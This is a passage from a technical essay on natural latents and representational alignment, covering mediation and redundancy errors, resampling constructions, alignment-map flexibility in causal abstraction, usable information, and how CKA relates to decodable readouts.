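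2. Measure redundancy. The same network processes the second picture, and the same rule gives it a cluster number. If the eight numbers are equally common and agree in 98% of pairs, with disagreements spread evenly, the second number leaves 0.20 bits of uncertainty about the first. The redundancy error cannot be larger, since X₂ determines its own cluster number.
3. Calculate the mediation error, using the formula below.
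4. Translate between the networks. A lookup table predicts one network's cluster number from the other's for the same picture. The researcher also predicts it from the other network's activations, first with a linear map and then with more flexible ones. All tests use new pictures.
5. Compute a matching score for the same concept. For each pair of corresponding clusters, the researcher projects the activations onto the directions of the two cluster centres and correlates the projections, with shuffled pictures as a baseline.

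For a latent computed from the observables, the identity from *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* becomes

$$I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda)=I(X_1;X_2)-H(\Lambda)+H(\Lambda|X_1)+H(\Lambda|X_2)$$

Here the pictures share 3 bits of information, and X₁ determines the cluster number, which has 3 bits of entropy. The mediation error is therefore at most 3 − 3 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 bits. If the second network does equally well, the inequality between mediators and redunds implies that each network's cluster number leaves at most 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the other's.

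Step 4 measures that uncertainty directly, but only for the mediators that the researcher has tested. The conclusion extends to other mediators only if the errors are small.

The table shows how to interpret the main combinations of results.

| Mediation and redundancy errors | Translation on new pictures | Matching score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small for both networks | Works with a linear map | High | The networks share a natural latent, and the theorem explains why. |
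| Small for both networks | Works from activations only with a flexible map | Low | They share a natural latent in different forms, as Q and R share C. |
| Small for both networks | Fails even between cluster numbers | High or low | An estimate is wrong, because the theorem rules this out. |
| Large | Works | High | The concept is the same under both standards, but the theorem does not explain the agreement. Similar training might. |
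| Large | Leaves much uncertainty | High | The score probably reflects a correlate, as with fur and dogs. |
| Large | Fails | Low | These candidates differ, but the data may still have a natural latent that neither captures. |

Results for hundreds of concepts could be informative, though a single concept would prove little. If most matched concepts had large errors, natural latents would explain little of the agreement that matching studies find. If many natural latents had low matching scores, those studies would be missing much of what networks share.

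A single concept will rarely be a good mediator in real data. If two halves of a photograph share 300 bits of information, a 3-bit label leaves at least 297 of them unexplained. The researcher could still measure the label's redundancy and use a whole layer as the mediator, but this would support only the one-way conclusion that the layer determines the label.

### Finding a latent without naming it first

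Clustering may miss a natural latent. The resampling construction, which redraws each observable given the others, can in principle produce one directly from their distribution. In the four-coin world, redrawing X₁ given X₂ keeps C but draws new values of S and D. Redrawing X₂ given X₁ keeps C but draws a new value of T. The result is C plus noise, which is a stochastic natural latent.

The construction's redundancy error limits its mediation error, so a researcher needs to check only redundancy. Its inventors also proved that, with at least three observables, the construction's redundancy error is below 16ε if any latent has all its errors below ε. On a test system of normal variables, the construction had a redundancy error of 2.13 bits, so no latent for that system has all its errors below about 0.13 bits.

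For two observables, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) replaces the resampling result that Gillen and Harwood had shown to be wrong. The new proof instead measures error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. This divergence never exceeds one bit, so it can be small even when the KL divergence is large, and the result does not fit directly into the inequality between mediators and redunds.

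Resampling could also help search a network's features for redunds. An image generator would repaint the first picture using only the second, and the researcher would run the network on the original and repainted versions. A feature that is a redund must have the same value in both, because the second picture determines that value. One set of repainted pictures could test every feature in a dictionary. The test depends on the generator's quality, since a generator that ignored the second picture's colour would make colour look non-redundant.

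In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest searching datasets for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. These three mediation conditions are the conditions for a stochastic natural latent, with one of the variables as the latent. For example, suppose someone draws a card of the same colour from each of three packs. Any one card reveals the colour, and given the colour, the other two cards are independent. After finding such a triple, one would look for the constraint that links the variables, which here is the shared colour.

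A dictionary of 32,768 features contains nearly six trillion triples, so a search would need to narrow them down. Most features are also active so rarely that they share almost no information with anything, and triples of them would pass with tiny errors. The errors therefore have to be small relative to the information the features share.

Almudévar and Ortega come closest to measuring these conditions in networks. They define two layers as functionally similar for a task if each mediates between the other and the correct answer. This definition covers two of the three conditions on a triple. The third, that the answer accounts for everything the layers share, is unlikely to hold for most layers. They trained maps in both directions between 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks, and often found that only one direction worked well. They reported ratios of accuracy instead of errors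 in bits, and their observables would be a layer and an answer, not two parts of the world.

Daniel C, in *Daniel C's Shortform*, proposes a simpler objective for a search. For n observables, the redundancy errors add up to

$$\sum_i H(\Lambda|X_i)=n\,H(\Lambda)-\sum_i I(X_i;\Lambda)$$

If the latent's entropy is fixed, raising the sum of its mutual information with each observable lowers these errors. By its formula, the mediation error also falls if the latent is a function of the observables. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests that maximising this sum would probably be easier to compute than optimising both conditions directly. But someone still has to choose the entropy. If it were set to two bits in the four-coin world, the search would have to supplement C with information that the observables do not share.

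### How flexible the translation may be

A linear map cannot recover C from Q, even though Q determines C. Allowing every possible map solves this but creates a worse problem, because some map could then recover almost any concept from almost any layer, even in an untrained network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this problem for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and recodes the activations with a reversible *alignment map*, so that a variable in the algorithm occupies its own set of coordinates. The researcher then transfers those coordinates from one run to the other. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change in the same way as the algorithm's output does when that variable is transferred.

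Sutter and colleagues prove that if alignment maps can take any form, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that there are countably many inputs, that each layer gives different inputs different activations, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output.

Their experiments included networks that could not do the task being tested. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should answer "Juana". The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible alignment map, the test gave perfect results for untrained Pythia models of every size. The largest, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned almost perfectly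 throughout training. Linear maps approached that level only once the model was fully trained.

These tests used held-out examples, so testing on new data is not enough to guard against an overly powerful map. A more useful control is an untrained network with the same architecture. If the map works equally well there, we can learn nothing from its success about what training produced. The proof shows only that a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues note that it does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data.

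Comparing cluster numbers avoids much of this problem. A map between two variables with eight values each is a small table, so it cannot compute the colour from other details of a picture. The rule that assigns activations to clusters is still flexible, so the researcher should fix it for each network before looking at the other.

The case for allowing non-linear maps depends partly on how often networks need them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form, but it mentions small recurrent networks that repeat sequences using clearly non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence strong that some concepts are encoded non-linearly, but their claim is about neural networks in general. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable starting point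 for language models, although researchers who mostly use linear tools are less likely to find exceptions.

### Information that a limited observer can use

Instead of choosing one map, a researcher can report how much uncertainty remains under each of several families of maps. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a suitable measure. Let 𝒱 be the set of predictors that an observer may use. Each predictor f takes a value of X and gives probabilities for Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any of them can reach:

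$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

*Usable information* is the amount by which knowing X lowers this loss. It equals mutual information if 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, and it is proportional to R² if the predictors are linear with normally distributed errors of fixed variance.

For Q and C, usable information is zero if the predictor can only take a weighted sum of the neurons and convert it into a probability. It rises to one bit if the predictor can also multiply the neurons. Researchers could report both figures instead of arguing about which is correct.

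Processing can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does, but it can never increase mutual information. The proof that a mediator determines every redund therefore doesn't carry over automatically to limited observers. An exact version does hold for linear maps if all the premises are linear too. Suppose a concept is a linear function of X₁ and also of X₂, and that the best linear prediction of X₂ from a network's activation does not improve when X₁ is added as a predictor. Then the concept is a linear function of the activation.

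This holds because a formula gives the concept from X₂, and applying that formula to the predicted value of X₂ produces the best linear prediction of the concept. If the predictor can use X₁, the prediction is perfect. By assumption X₁ adds nothing, so the prediction from the activation alone must also be perfect.

R satisfies these premises in the four-coin world. Q does not, because X₁ lists C separately and so improves the linear prediction of X₂. A researcher who allows only linear translations should therefore measure mediation with linear predictors. Otherwise, passing the mediation test would not imply that the linear translation should work. The linear premises are hard to satisfy for pictures because few concepts are linear functions of pixels, so the researcher may need to encode the observables first.

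### Similarity scores as averages over decoding tasks

Matching scores also have an interpretation in terms of prediction. Suppose someone assigns a number to every input and looks for the best linear readout of those numbers from each network. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove that linear CKA measures how well two networks' readouts agree, on average, over random assignments:

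$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathbb E_z\,\langle Xw_z,\,Yv_z\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_z\|Xw_z\|^2\;\mathbb E_z\|Yv_z\|^2}}$$

Here z is the list of assigned numbers, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The weights w_z and v_z give each network's best readout of z, subject to a penalty on large weights.

That penalty explains why high-variance features dominate CKA. A neuron with small activations needs a large weight to have much effect on the readout, and the penalty discourages large weights. In R, if 10S and C correlate equally with the target, 10S contributes 100 times as much to the readout. R and V share the neuron 10S, so their readouts nearly agree for almost any random target. Penalizing the size of the readout instead of the weights gives the average squared canonical correlation, which counts S and C equally.

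Most random targets are unrelated to any concept. In the four-coin world, for example, a target might assign eight unrelated numbers to the eight possible inputs. A high average over such targets therefore does not guarantee that two networks match on any particular concept.

Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparing readouts for a fixed target could help test specific hypotheses. If the target is C, this comparison gives the same result as a linear probe. The readouts from P and R are identical, and those from Q and V are zero.

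Procrustes distance gives a stronger guarantee than CKA. If the Procrustes distance between two networks' suitably scaled activations is small, the networks' readouts must be close on average. But the readouts can also be close when the distance is large, particularly if the networks differ in many dimensions. These results apply to a fixed, finite set of inputs, so they do not show how well the readouts would agree on new ones.

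### Estimating the errors

Counting is enough to estimate mutual information for cluster numbers. With 10,000 pairs of pictures and an eight-by-eight table of counts, the bias is typically below 0.01 bits. Mutual information is much harder to estimate for whole layers because almost every activation in a sample is unique. In a table of counts, the activation would therefore appear to determine any label perfectly, even a random one.

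Testing a trained predictor on new data avoids this mistake. On average, its loss is at least the true conditional entropy, so it gives a cautious estimate of a redundancy error. Mediation is harder to estimate because it requires the difference between two uncertainties, and an error in either can make that difference too large or too small.

The formula used in the picture experiment requires an estimate of I(X₁;X₂) instead, and that estimate can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues describe a common method whose estimates cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, which is 10 bits for 1,024 examples. If the observables shared 300 bits, a redundant 10-bit latent would look like a perfect mediator. Another method has no such limit, but its variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information. Artificial data avoid the problem because the researcher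 knows how much information the observables share.

Usable information is easier to estimate if the set of predictors is not too complex. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error usually shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. For linear prediction between vectors of length at most one, with bounded weights, they guarantee an error of at most about 0.05 bits for a million samples, at 95% confidence. The actual error may be much smaller, but a study of rare features could not rely on this guarantee, because such features may have less than 0.05 bits of entropy.

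The number of observables also affects the error bound that Wentworth and Lorell prove. The bound would be much looser for 196 observables, one for each patch of a photograph, than for two. As with the die rolls, a researcher can fix this by grouping the patches, for example into the left and right halves of the photograph. Dependence between patches in the same half would then no longer count as a mediation error.

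Grouping also weakens the conclusion, because a concept visible in both halves may not be visible in every patch. Adjacent halves also share details that few concepts would explain, such as edges that cross the boundary. Leaving out a strip down the middle would remove many of these details. Wentworth and Lorell's informal examples rely on similar separation, either between distant chunks of a gas or between two times far enough apart that only a conserved quantity still connects them.

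Pooling data from different sources can also hide a failure of mediation. Suppose the two objects face the same way in half of the pairs and opposite ways in the other half, and nothing else in the pictures shows which half a pair belongs to. In the pooled data, the two directions are independent, so colour appears to mediate perfectly. Within each half, one picture's direction determines the other's, and colour leaves one bit unexplained. Redundancy is less vulnerable, because the error in either half can be at most twice the error in the pooled data. The researcher should therefore estimate mediation separately for each known source.
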